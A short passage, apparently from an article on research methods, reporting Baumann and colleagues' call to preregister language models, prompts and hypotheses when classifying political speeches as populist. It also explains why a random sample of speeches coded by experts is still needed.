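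Baumann and colleagues also want researchers to register their models, prompts and hypotheses before the analysis and to report the results of every registered combination. This makes it harder to search for a convenient result and hide the search. It also shows readers how much a finding depends on the choice of model and prompt. If party A looks more populist under 19 of 20 combinations, the finding probably doesn't depend on one lucky prompt. But all 20 could still misclassify references to "the people" in the same way, so the researcher still needs the random sample of speeches coded by experts.
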